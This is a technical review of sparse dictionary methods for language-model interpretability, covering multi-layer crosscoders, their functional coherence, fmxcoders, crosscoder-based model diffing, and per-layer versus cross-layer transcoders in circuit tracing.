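A latent's decoder can shrink gradually across layers for more than one reason. If it is half as long at layer 12 as at layer 8, the feature may be half as strong at layer 12 on every token, or it may be at full strength on half the tokens and absent on the rest. Half the length minimizes the squared error in both cases, since the decoder's length can't vary from token to token. Lawson and colleagues found that the latents of a multi-layer SAE seldom stay active across many layers on a single token, so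 the second explanation is plausible. A crosscoder can't distinguish the two, because it gives each latent a single activation for all the layers on each token.

The plots also show only which layers a latent writes to, not which layers activate it. Demou and colleagues found that in a standard crosscoder, an average latent's activation depends on only about two of the eight layers, even when its decoder vectors have large norms at nearly all of them.

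The latents' directions changed too. Lindsey and colleagues picked three to illustrate the range:

- One turned gradually, over about the same number of layers as it took to fade.
- Another kept a fairly stable direction wherever it was strong.
- A third stayed strong throughout the model while its direction changed rapidly.

Lindsey and colleagues also looked at 36 randomly chosen latents. Most had directions that were much more stable across layers than chance would predict but still drifted substantially, even between layers where the latent was strong. Two random directions in a 2,000-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, so directions could be well above chance and still have little in common. The drift is more informative, because a feature that the residual stream merely carried forward would keep its direction. They conclude that the layers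 do more than pass these features along.

It is less certain whether the features themselves change direction. Suppose a feature keeps direction u and strength 1 throughout the model, and a later layer responds to it by writing a new feature of strength 1 along v, perpendicular to u. If the two features always occur together, the crosscoder can use one latent for both, with direction u at the early layers and u + v at the later ones. These directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, which looks like a 45-degree turn even though the original feature's direction is still u.

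A researcher could separate the two cases by undoing the rescaling of the layers and measuring the component of the later decoder vector along the earlier one. If that component is as long as the earlier vector, the model has added something to the feature. If it is shorter, the model has erased some or all of the feature, or moved it.

A crosscoder can also show which groups of layers share latents. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of different sizes, then sorted the layers into four overlapping groups by which latents were strong in them. One group covered the early layers of all three models and another covered the late layers. The other two covered the middle layers, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger models. This fits the idea that processing happens in stages, and suggests that larger models develop new kinds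 of features mainly in the middle layers. The analysis is preliminary, and the researchers had not yet looked at which features were responsible for the grouping.

### A crosscoder around one MLP

Lindsey and colleagues trained a smaller crosscoder on the residual stream just before an MLP and on the MLP's output, to see how a single layer could change a feature's direction. The encoder reads only the residual stream, but the decoder reconstructs both. A latent can therefore help reconstruct the residual stream, the MLP output, or both.

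The researchers compared each latent's decoder lengths in the two places and found three clear groups. Some latents were almost entirely in the stream before the MLP, some almost entirely in the output, and some in both. The output-only latents represent what the MLP has newly computed. Because the encoder receives only the MLP's input, researchers can estimate what each of these latents was computed from. They multiply its encoder direction by the decoder direction of each latent in the input, then weight the result by how active the input latent is.

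One output-only latent was active on words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs were latents for individual such words in particular contexts. Lindsey and colleagues often saw the MLP combine specific cases into a more abstract concept in this way.

The latents in both places are more directly relevant to drift. Lindsey and colleagues selected those with between 30 and 70 percent of their total decoder length in the MLP output and compared their two directions. On average, the directions had a weak positive relationship, but the results varied widely. They suggest that MLPs relay many features without nonlinear change but write them in a new direction. Since the MLP adds its output to the residual stream, the relayed copy would change the feature's overall direction.

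The size of the turn depends on how strong the copy is. A copy at right angles to the original turns the combined direction by 45 degrees if it is equally strong, but by only about 11 degrees if it is a fifth as strong. We can't infer the copy's strength from the 30 to 70 percent range if the researchers rescaled the two sets of activations separately, as they did in the 18-layer experiment. An MLP's output is usually much shorter than the stream it adds to, so the copy could be weak even if the decoder lengths are equal after rescaling. A weak copy would cause only a small turn at each layer, but these turns could build up over many layers.

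It is also unclear whether the copy represents the same feature. An MLP that writes "is in France" whenever it reads "Paris" would produce the same pattern, because the two features are active on the same tokens. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to look at how later layers use the new direction. But other evidence suggests that MLPs compute part of their output linearly. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) gave transcoders an extra linear path from the MLP's input to its output, which improved their predictions at a given L0.

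### Where a feature arose

The 18-layer crosscoder is *acausal*, meaning that its encoder reads every layer, including layers after the one it is reconstructing. This makes it a poor tool for finding where a feature arose.

Suppose the model doesn't represent the word "bank" as a river bank until layer 12. An acausal latent for river banks can activate based on layers 12 to 18 but may also write to layer 4, because every token that activates it has the word "bank" there, and adding a little of that word's direction reduces the error. Layer 4 represents only which word is present, but the latent makes the river-bank feature seem weakly present there and seem to drift toward its final direction. The layer where the decoder is longest isn't necessarily where the feature arises, since a feature can become stronger at later layers.

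Deleting an acausal latent to test its effect raises a related problem. Its activation depends on the late layers, so researchers have to run the whole model once to compute it, then go back and choose where to intervene. If they subtract the latent at a single layer, the choice of layer is arbitrary. Subtracting it at every layer can remove too much. If the feature keeps its direction, the first subtraction already removes it from all the later layers, and each further one pushes the model in the opposite direction.

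An acausal crosscoder also doesn't describe how one layer's latents produce the next layer's. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that, at an average MLP neuron, the latent with the largest effect accounted for only about 30 percent of the combined effect of all the latents, so most neurons responded to several latents at once. A different training loss raised this share to 60 percent with almost no increase in reconstruction error. Two crosscoders can therefore reconstruct a model's activations about equally well and still give quite different accounts of what its neurons respond to.

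### Weakly causal crosscoders

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by restricting the layers that a latent reads from.

| Version | A latent reads | It rebuilds or predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All layers | All layers |
| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | One layer | Only what the model computes after that point |

Lindsey and colleagues tried a strictly causal version, the CLT, which reads the residual stream and predicts MLP outputs. Barez and colleagues use "causal" differently, for any crosscoder that reads only from the current layer and earlier ones.

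A weakly causal latent that reads at layer 5 can't use information from layer 12, so if it is active, the information that activates it is already in the residual stream at layer 5. That information may have been there earlier too, though reading a feature as soon as it is clear can lower the training loss, because a latent that reads earlier can help reconstruct more layers.

Lindsey and colleagues found that with this restriction, a weakly causal crosscoder needed three to four times as many latents as an acausal one to perform equally well. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that features form gradually. If a feature's strength grows from 0.3 to 0.6 to 1 over three layers, a latent that reads from the first layer gets only a weak signal. It also can't respond to anything the later layers add or erase, so the crosscoder needs more latents to correct its predictions.

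The weakly causal version was slightly more compute-efficient than the acausal crosscoder and slightly less so than separate SAEs. It needs many more latents, but each latent has fewer directions. With 18 layers, an acausal latent has 36 directions, 18 for the encoder and 18 for the decoder. A weakly causal latent has one encoder direction and, if the latents are spread evenly over the layers, an average of 9.5 decoder directions, for a total of 10.5. This reduction by a factor of about 3.4 roughly cancels the increase in the number of latents.

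Most of the remaining compute is in the decoders, and much of it can be avoided. Only a few latents are active on any token, and the others contribute nothing to the reconstruction, so a program can skip them. Lindsey and colleagues used a simple implementation that doesn't skip inactive latents, and they think that if it did, weakly causal crosscoders might need less compute than separate SAEs.

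McDougall and colleagues used a similar shortcut to train weakly causal crosscoders for every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In a simple implementation of these crosscoders, compute grows with the square of the number of layers, but skipping inactive latents makes it grow roughly linearly. The number of weights still grows with the square, so they had to split the decoders across many devices. Their crosscoders cover only four layers of each model, at 25, 50, 65 and 85 percent of its depth.

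To save more compute, McDougall and colleagues started from SAEs they had already trained on single layers. Simply combining the SAEs' latents gave many duplicates, so they selected latents one SAE at a time, from the earliest layer to the latest. Whenever they chose a latent, they ruled out the most similar latent in each later SAE, comparing the chosen latent's decoder direction with the later latents' encoder directions. They then trained the combined dictionary as a crosscoder while gradually lowering its L0.

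The decoder directions stayed fairly close to their starting values throughout training. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that single-layer SAEs already contain good approximations of the features a crosscoder needs. The directions may also have stayed close because gradient descent often settles on a solution near its starting point. Training a second crosscoder from random weights and comparing the two dictionaries would help separate these explanations.

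## Whether crosscoder latents depend on more than one layer

Demou and colleagues found that latents in their standard crosscoders write to nearly all eight layers on average but respond to only about two. They conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to find features that span layers.

### Two measures of spread

Demou and colleagues summarize how a latent spreads over the layers with a ratio that they call *coherence*:

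coherence = (sum of the latent's dependence on each layer) / (its largest dependence on any one layer)

With L layers, the ratio ranges from 1, for a latent that depends on a single layer, to L, for one that depends equally on all of them. *Norm coherence* uses the length of the latent's decoder direction at each layer as the measure of dependence on that layer. For *functional coherence*, the researchers set one layer's vector to zero before it enters the encoder, recompute the latent's activation, and record the change as a share of the original activation, averaged over tokens.

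Here is an invented latent that covers four layers and has an offset of zero:

| Layer | Contribution to the activation | Change if the layer is zeroed | Decoder length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 75% | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 15% | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 7.5% | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 2.5% | 0.8 |

Its norm coherence is 3.6/1.0 = 3.6, close to the maximum of 4. Its functional coherence is 100/75, or about 1.3.

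Trained crosscoders show the same gap. In a standard crosscoder on eight neighboring middle layers of Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged above 7, but functional coherence averaged about 2.

A latent scores 2 if it depends equally on two layers, but also if it gets half its dependence from one layer and the rest in equal parts from the other seven. Zeroing a layer also removes any offset that all tokens share, which can make the layer seem more important than it is. Replacing the layer's activations with their average vector would avoid this.

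### Why a latent might rely on one layer

Demou and colleagues propose two causes. First, a crosscoder learns a separate set of weights for each layer, and nothing ties a latent's weights at one layer to its weights at another. Second, the training loss does not penalize latents for relying on a single layer.

The second cause is easy to verify. Suppose a feature has the same strength s at all eight layers, and the encoder gives the layers weights w₁ to w₈. The latent's activation is then

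s (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₈)

Any weights that add up to 1 give the same activation, reconstruction and loss. The loss therefore doesn't determine whether all the weight is on layer 3, which gives a functional coherence of 1, or split equally across the eight layers, which gives a functional coherence of 8.

The first cause is less convincing for the decoder. A latent has a single activation per token, shared across all the layers, so its decoder directions already have to suit the same set of tokens.

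### Shared factors and hidden layers

The proposed remedy, the *fmxcoder*, has one part for each cause.

To tie the weights together, Demou and colleagues stack the eight encoder matrices into a three-dimensional block of numbers, with one axis for the coordinates of the vector, one for the latents and one for the layers. A standard crosscoder learns every number in the block separately. An fmxcoder computes them from smaller sets of learned numbers, called factors. In the simpler of two versions, the weight for coordinate j, latent i and layer ℓ is

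Σᵣ W(j, r) · U(i, r) · V(ℓ, r)

All the latents share each term r's direction W and layer profile V, and U sets how much of that term each latent uses. The main version, a *tensor ring*, replaces the single numbers with small matrices, so the same layer profile can work differently for different latents. The decoder has its own factors.

Demou and colleagues hide layers at random during training to discourage the crosscoder from relying on one layer. For every token, each layer's vector has probability p of being replaced by zeros before it reaches the encoder, but the crosscoder still has to reconstruct all eight original vectors. Their main experiments use p = 0.05, which hides at least one layer on about a third of tokens.

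For the feature that is equally strong everywhere, hiding layers breaks the tie. A latent that reads only layer 3 loses its whole activation on 5 percent of tokens, so the expected squared error is 5 percent of the feature's squared size. If it reads an eighth from each layer, the expected error is

p² + p(1 − p)/8

or about 0.8 percent. Spreading out now reduces the loss.

### Which part of the remedy helped

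Demou and colleagues tested the dictionaries on six classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or a review's sentiment. For each task, they chose the single latent that best separated the classes on training examples and measured its F1 score on new ones. The table shows the average F1 score in percent, followed by the mean squared reconstruction error.

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B | Gemma 2 2B |
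|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 65.7 / 0.53 | 65.0 / 0.03 | 64.6 / 0.22 | 64.8 / 1.58 |
| Standard crosscoder | 67.6 / 0.64 | 47.4 / 0.05 | 47.0 / 0.31 | 51.2 / 3.29 |
| fmxcoder, no hidden layers | 78.3 / 0.32 | 74.3 / 0.03 | 78.4 / 0.22 | 81.9 / 2.03 |
| fmxcoder, p = 0.05 | 73.5 / 0.33 | 68.1 / 0.03 | 71.2 / 0.23 | 73.0 / 2.07 |

Demou and colleagues report that fmxcoders raise F1 by 10 to 30 points over the standard crosscoder, cut the error by 25 to 50 percent, and roughly double functional coherence. No single dictionary achieves all three. The version that doesn't hide layers achieves the full gain in F1, but its functional coherence stays near 2. Hiding layers doubles the coherence but lowers F1 by 5 to 9 points. Both versions reduce the error by about the same amount.

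Both also have higher F1 scores than the separate SAEs in all four models. Their reconstructions are better than the SAEs' in GPT-2 small, about equal in the Pythia models, and worse in Gemma.

More detailed tests on Pythia-410M show the same trade-off. As p rose from 0 to 0.1, functional coherence rose from about 2 to about 4, the error hardly changed, and F1 fell by up to 14 points. Shrinking the factors to an eighth of their original size made the reconstructions worse, but functional coherence stayed between 1.5 and 2.1 when no layers were hidden. Tying the weights more tightly therefore didn't make latents read from more layers, which is evidence against the first proposed cause. But hiding layers made little difference in a standard crosscoder, so the increase in coherence apparently requires both changes.

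It is less clear why the factors help so much with F1 and error. Demou and colleagues describe the factors as low-rank, but they matched the total number of parameters in the main experiments, so the factors restrict the weights very little. In Pythia-410M, each latent's own matrix in the encoder has 302 × 27 = 8,154 numbers, compared with 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 encoder weights per latent in the standard crosscoder.

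Multiplying out an fmxcoder's factors gives a standard crosscoder with the same outputs. So there are standard crosscoders much better than the ones training produced. Each result comes from one training run, and all the crosscoders used the same optimizer settings, so other settings might have closed some of the gap.

The standard crosscoders seem to have trained badly. On news topics, the best latent in each of the two Pythia crosscoders had an F1 score of about 34 percent, and its activations barely differed between the classes. A language model also sorted the latents in Pythia-410M into those with a shared meaning and those that track surface patterns. It could clearly place only 3,312 of the standard crosscoder's 16,384 latents, compared with 10,398 of the fmxcoder's. The low functional coherence might therefore be less typical of crosscoders that train well, although the fmxcoder without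 hidden layers also scored about 2.

The language model's ratings are also the main evidence that fmxcoders find more meaningful latents. By these ratings, 1,324 latents had a shared meaning in the Pythia-410M fmxcoder, compared with 128 in the standard crosscoder. In Gemma, the counts were 3,319 and 405. But this comparison used only fmxcoders trained with some layers hidden, so the improvement could come entirely from the factors, which raised F1 without making the latents depend on more layers.

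### When one layer is enough

Examples from Demou and colleagues suggest that a latent with low functional coherence isn't necessarily local to one layer, although they treat low coherence as a sign that it is. In the Gemma fmxcoder, a latent for digits scored 1.0, while one for US states and cities scored 6.9 and one for negative words such as "regret" scored 7.0. But the model represents digits at more than one layer. A token's identity is among the most persistent information in the residual stream, and in the study by Cho and colleagues, the latents that matched best between layers were mostly for single tokens.

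The digit latent's norm coherence of 5.8 fits this explanation, because the latent helps reconstruct digits at many layers. It probably reads from one layer because one layer is enough to recognize a digit. High decoder norms don't prove persistence either, as the river-bank latent that writes to layer 4 showed.

Latents in weakly causal crosscoders always have a functional coherence of 1, yet Lindsey and colleagues found this design promising for studying circuits. The design needs extra latents, which suggests that reading from several layers can be useful. But weakly causal latents also can't write to earlier layers, so the reading restriction may explain only some of the extra latents. A cleaner experiment would let each latent read from any single layer and write to all of them.

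Hiding layers during training can also make a latent depend on several layers when the model's feature is in only one. Suppose the model computes "river bank" only at the last of the eight layers. When that layer is hidden, a latent can still be partly right by reading the word "bank" and the topic of rivers from the other seven. Its functional coherence goes up, although none of those seven layers contains the combined feature. This might explain some of the loss in F1, since a latent that relies on such clues will be active on some wrong tokens.

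### The same problem between two models

Researchers also use crosscoders to find latents that belong to only one of two models, such as a base model and its fine-tuned chat version. These crosscoders use the same equations as crosscoders across layers, so errors found in this setting may also occur across layers.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They found two ways the summed sparsity penalty can make shared features look exclusive to one model (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025).

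In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes a weak contribution altogether. Translated to layers, suppose a feature has strength s at some layer, and its latent has an activation of 1 and a decoder of length d there. That layer adds

(s − d)² + λd

to the loss, which is smallest at d = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature with strength 1 at layer 5 and 0.2 at layer 6 gets decoder lengths of 0.8 and 0. The latent seems to stop at layer 5, although the feature continues.

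*Latent decoupling* splits a shared feature between latents. If one latent has a decoder vector of length 1 in each of two layers, the summed penalty is 2 per unit of activation. Two latents that are active on the same tokens, each writing to one of the layers, can give the same total penalty and the same reconstruction, so a feature that persists across layers can appear as one early-layer latent and one late-layer latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this in a crosscoder trained on two models, with one latent for each model and identical decoder directions.

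*Latent scaling* detects both problems. For a latent that seems exclusive to the chat model, it finds the multiple of the latent's contribution to the chat model's vectors that best fits the base model's vectors, then divides it by the multiple that best fits the chat model's vectors. A ratio near 0 means the latent really is exclusive, and a ratio near 1 means the feature is equally present in both models. Repeating the fit on the base model's reconstruction error reveals shrinkage, because the crosscoder has left the feature out of the reconstruction. Repeating it on the reconstruction itself reveals decoupling, because other latents have supplied the feature.

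By this test, most of the 3,176 latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model were not. BatchTopK mostly fixed the problem because it doesn't directly penalize decoder length, and its limit on active latents discourages using two where one would do. Minder and colleagues also added chat latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. With BatchTopK, adding the half of the latents that looked most exclusive by decoder length reduced the difference from the chat model's predictions by 50 percent over the first nine tokens they measured, while adding the other half reduced it by 6 percent. With the summed penalty, decoder length did not identify the more important latents.

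To work across layers, latent scaling would have to fit a new direction at each layer. It uses the same direction for both models, which is reasonable for a model and its fine-tuned copy, but across layers it would miss a feature whose direction changes.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) report the opposite error in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. They compared two small models with different architectures, trained separately from scratch. A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared although their directions in the two models were almost perpendicular, and the researchers concluded that it overestimates what the models share. Perpendicular directions are weak evidence for this, because separately trained models can represent the same features in rotated coordinates, as McCann found with copies of Pythia-70m. Even a truly shared feature would therefore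 usually have unrelated directions in the two models. For the same reason, perpendicular directions in distant layers are weak evidence that a latent is not shared between them.

### Reserving latents in advance

Some researchers decide before training which latents to share. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used artificial data with known features to investigate why latents exclusive to one model are active so often. They reproduced this pattern only when the crosscoder had few latents to spare. A latent for a shared feature reduces the error in both models, so it lowers the training loss about twice as much as a latent for a feature in only one. In a crosscoder on eight layers, a latent for a feature present at every layer would lower the loss about eight times as much as one for an equally strong feature at a single layer. A small dictionary will therefore favor persistent features, even if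 the model has many local ones.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues responded by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features. These latents have the same direction in both models and a sparsity penalty only 10 to 20 percent of the usual size. They captured much of what the models have in common, which left the exclusive latents active less often and easier to interpret. This ratio didn't work for the separately trained models of Chaudhari and colleagues, who needed a penalty of about 70 percent of the usual size. Requiring a latent to have the same direction in both models is also a stronger assumption when the models were trained separately, and it would be for distant layers too.

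*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses dedicated feature crosscoders, which also reserve latents for each model alone. A latent reserved for model A can't read from or write to model B. On artificial data with 2,048 known features, this design found more of the features exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false positives. Some of the reserved latents had learned features that both models shared. Reserving a latent for one model therefore doesn't prove that its feature is exclusive to that model, just as high coherence after training with hidden layers doesn't prove that a feature spans layers.

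### Discovered or imposed sharing

Reconstruction error can't show whether sharing comes from the model or from the training method. Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated and standard crosscoders both explained 81.7 percent of the variance on a pair of real language models, although they divided the latents differently. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) shows theoretically that, for paired data such as images and captions, a dictionary with separate latents for each type of data can under certain conditions be turned into one with better-aligned latents at a similar reconstruction loss.

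Functional coherence can't settle whether a latent depends on more than one layer either if layers were hidden during training, because the test removes layers in the same way. Kaneko and colleagues faced a similar problem with a method that trains the latents at one layer to predict those at the next. Their measures of correspondence between neighboring layers overlap with that training objective, so they rely mainly on interventions and ablations for independent evidence.

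A more independent test would train a new linear readout at each layer to predict a latent's activations. If the readouts all work equally well, the information is available at every layer, even if the crosscoder reads only one. *SPARC* (2025) uses a similar idea during training by requiring latents computed from one source to also reconstruct the others. A readout could still succeed by combining clues such as "bank" and "rivers", so researchers would also need to intervene. If a feature persists from layer 5 to layer 9, removing it just after layer 5 should weaken the readout at layer 9, unless a layer in between computes it again.

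Researchers could use artificial data to test the effect of hiding layers directly. They could create some features that are present at all eight layers and others that are present at only one, with related clues at the other seven, then train crosscoders with and without hiding layers. If hiding layers raises functional coherence as much for the one-layer features as for the eight-layer ones, a high score is weak evidence that the model itself shares a feature across layers.

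## Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders in circuit tracing

SAEs and crosscoders reconstruct a model's activations, so they show what the model represents at each layer. In *circuit tracing*, researchers try to work out which latents produced which others, and which led to the output. Much of this computation happens inside MLPs, where the effect of one SAE latent on another is hard to trace.

### Following a latent through an MLP

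Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why it is hard to trace circuits through an MLP using SAE latents. An SAE latent typically combines many neurons, each of which applies its own nonlinear function, so how much a latent before the MLP affects one after it depends on the rest of the input.

In the river-bank example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(p + q − 1), where p is the strength of "this word is *bank*" and q is the strength of "this text is about rivers". When q is 1, raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the output by 0.1, but when q is 0, raising p from 0 to 1 has no effect. The effect of p measured in one sentence may therefore not hold in another.

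Transcoders avoid this problem by standing in for the MLP. A transcoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

prediction = W_dec z + b_dec

and training minimizes

‖MLP(x) − prediction‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

This is much like an SAE's loss, but with the MLP's output as the target. In the example, a transcoder could have a "river bank" latent that reads p and q with a weight of 1 each and has an offset of −1. The nonlinear step is now inside a latent that researchers can label, and everything that feeds into the latent is linear. Leaving normalization aside, a latent s in one layer's transcoder contributes

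aₛ (dₛ · eₜ)

to the input of a latent t in a later one, on the same token. The activation aₛ depends on the text, but the product of s's decoder direction and t's encoder direction is always the same.

The same arithmetic can give a rough idea of a latent's meaning without running any text. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder direction by every token's starting vector. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the latent is active on Polish and similar surnames. They also rated 50 transcoder latents and 50 SAE latents from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, and could interpret 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents. Transcoders therefore seem about as easy to interpret as SAEs.

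A large fixed product doesn't always mean that one latent affects the other. Millions of latents share the residual stream, so two that are never active on the same text can still have overlapping directions. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found many such pairs even among the largest products, which is one reason they mostly trace one prompt at a time.

### From one layer to all later ones

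Training a separate transcoder for each MLP gives a set of PLTs. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and y(ℓ) is the output of that layer's MLP, a PLT computes its latents' activations and then predicts y(ℓ) from them:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

The CLT of Ameisen and colleagues has the same kind of encoder, but its prediction for layer ℓ adds up contributions from the latents of that layer and every earlier one:

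ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

A set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) is a special case of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) in which every decoder except ℓ→ℓ is zero. Researchers can train PLTs one at a time, but they have to train all the layers of a CLT together because latents at different layers help predict the same output. For example, latents at layers 1 to 5 all help predict the output of MLP 5.

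The CLT's training loss is

Σℓ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σℓ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖Dᵢ(ℓ)‖ aᵢ(ℓ))

where Dᵢ(ℓ) is all of a latent's decoder directions joined into one long vector, and λ and c are constants. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active latent adds about λ to the loss no matter how many layers it writes to. If the MLPs of ten layers all write the same feature, ten separate latents could add up to 10λ, while one CLT latent adds at most λ. The penalty therefore rewards merging copies of a feature, whether or not the copies do different jobs in the computation.

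Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The largest CLT for the research model had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent and an L0 of 88. For Haiku, the error was 21.7 percent and the L0 was 235.

### The replacement model

Replacing all of a model's MLPs with transcoders gives a *replacement model*, in which attention works as before. Running this model is a hard test of the transcoders because they were trained on the original model's activations but now receive activations that contain the errors of earlier transcoders. These errors build up from layer to layer.

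The largest CLT for the 18-layer model led to the same next token as the original on 50 percent of the test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the test used only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80 percent confident. PLTs matched the original less often than CLTs.

A model that agrees half the time isn't a reliable guide to any particular answer. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model*, with two changes:

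- At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the MLP's real output and the CLT's prediction.
- They hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at the values they had in the original run.

The output now matches the original exactly, but only because of the corrections, so the match is no longer evidence that the latents are right.

### What an edge adds up

With attention and normalization fixed, the latents' thresholds are the only nonlinear steps left. The *attribution graph* shows the linear connections between the remaining parts. Its nodes are the tokens' starting vectors, the active latents, the errors that the researchers added back, and the most likely next tokens. An edge from s to t is the amount that s contributes to t's input, and the edges into a latent add up to its input before the threshold.

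In a CLT, one edge can combine writes at several layers. For two latents on the same token, and ignoring attention, the edge is

aₛ (dₛ(ℓₛ) + dₛ(ℓₛ + 1) + … + dₛ(ℓₜ − 1)) · eₜ

where s reads at layer ℓₛ and t reads at layer ℓₜ. Suppose s reads at layer 2 with an activation of 2, and t reads at layer 5. If the products of t's encoder direction with what s writes at layers 2, 3 and 4 are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, the edge is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Anything s writes at layer 5 or later comes too late to affect t.

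A PLT latent with the same direction at layer 2 would have an edge of 0.6. If the MLPs at layers 3 and 4 also processed the feature, the PLTs for those layers would need their own latents, which would add nodes and edges to the graph. The CLT's single edge is simpler, but it doesn't show what each layer contributed unless someone breaks the sum down again.

The full formula also includes the effects of s's output that attention carries to other tokens. But because the attention patterns are fixed, neither design can explain why the model attended to particular tokens. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt".

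### Path length, completeness and replacement

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To compare graphs, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the edges along it. They then use three measures, the last two of which *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) also defines in words:

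- **Average path length** is the average number of edges on a path from the prompt's tokens to the output, with stronger paths counting for more.
- **Completeness** is the share of a node's input that comes from latents or tokens instead of errors, averaged over the graph, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.
- **Replacement** is the share of the influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens along paths made up entirely of latents, with no error along the way.

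| Measure | CLT, 10 million latents | PLTs, 10 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Each figure in the table appears next to a link to an example graph, so the path lengths apparently describe one prompt and the two scores another. Ameisen and colleagues also averaged the measures over 260 prompts. The CLT again had shorter paths, and switching from PLTs to a CLT improved the scores more than any other change they tried.

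The two designs are almost equal in completeness but far apart in replacement, mostly because their path lengths differ. Suppose every node gets 80 percent of its input from latents or tokens and 20 percent from errors. Completeness is then 0.8, however long the paths are. Replacement falls with each added edge, because each edge is another chance for an error to enter. It is 0.8², or 0.64, if all the paths have two edges, and 0.8⁴, or 0.41, if they have four.

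Applying this formula to the table's completeness scores and path lengths gives 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 for the CLT and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 for the PLTs, close to the actual scores of 0.61 and 0.37. The calculation is rough, since it treats all paths as equally long and mixes two prompts. Still, it suggests that the CLT explains each step only slightly better than the PLTs do, and that its much higher replacement score comes mainly from having fewer steps, so path length and replacement are not independent evidence in its favor. The higher score is a real improvement if the steps the CLT leaves out were redundant copies, but if the model needed those steps, the CLT scores higher because it omits part of the computation.

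### Seven Copenhagen latents or one

In one example, Ameisen and colleagues asked the 18-layer model to complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for which the answer is Denmark. The PLT graph contains a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. In the CLT graph, this chain collapses into latents at layer 1.

The chain may arise because the residual stream grows across layers, so a feature from an earlier layer fades unless later layers amplify it. Each PLT then needs its own latent to represent its layer's contribution, while a single CLT latent can make all of these contributions from layer 1.

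This makes the graph easier to read, since nobody has to work out that the seven latents mean the same thing. It also lowers the risk of "chain-breaking", a term from Ameisen and colleagues. If one PLT fails to learn its Copenhagen latent, a researcher following the path backwards reaches an error node and has to stop. If each of seven layers had an independent 90 percent chance of learning its latent, the whole chain would be intact only 48 percent of the time.

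The CLT does not preserve the model's causal structure. Each step in the chain depends on the one before, whereas the CLT latent's activation at layer 1 determines everything it writes at later layers. The PLT graph also shows the Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforce each other over several layers. None of this appears in the CLT graph. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the model works this way, the CLT is unfaithful to it.

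The simplification is accurate for cross-layer superposition, where several layers compute one feature jointly, because a CLT latent reads once and writes at several layers. It misrepresents amplification, in which later layers strengthen a feature that an earlier layer wrote, because that process is a chain of steps. The CLT graph can look the same in both cases. PLTs keep the chain, but they can also split one jointly computed feature into pieces that look like separate steps.

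### The cost of all those decoders

A CLT latent needs a decoder direction for its own layer and another for every later one. Ameisen and colleagues' CLT covers 17 layers, because the first layer of their research model has no MLP. With one latent per layer, PLTs would have 17 encoder directions and 17 decoder directions. The CLT also has 17 encoder directions, but its latents have 17, 16, 15 and so on down to 1 decoder directions, or 153 in total. For L layers, the total is

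L(L + 1)/2

for each latent per layer. Doubling the number of layers therefore roughly quadruples the number of decoder directions. In the 17-layer case, the CLT has five times as many weights overall as PLTs with the same number of latents. The comparison at 10 million latents gave the CLT this advantage.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the designs using equal training compute, which allows the PLTs many more latents. The CLTs did better by some measures and about equally well by others. Each CLT latent takes more compute to train, but the CLT needs far fewer of them. They conclude that CLTs are at least as compute-efficient as PLTs, and probably more so, but add that PLTs can still produce interesting results.

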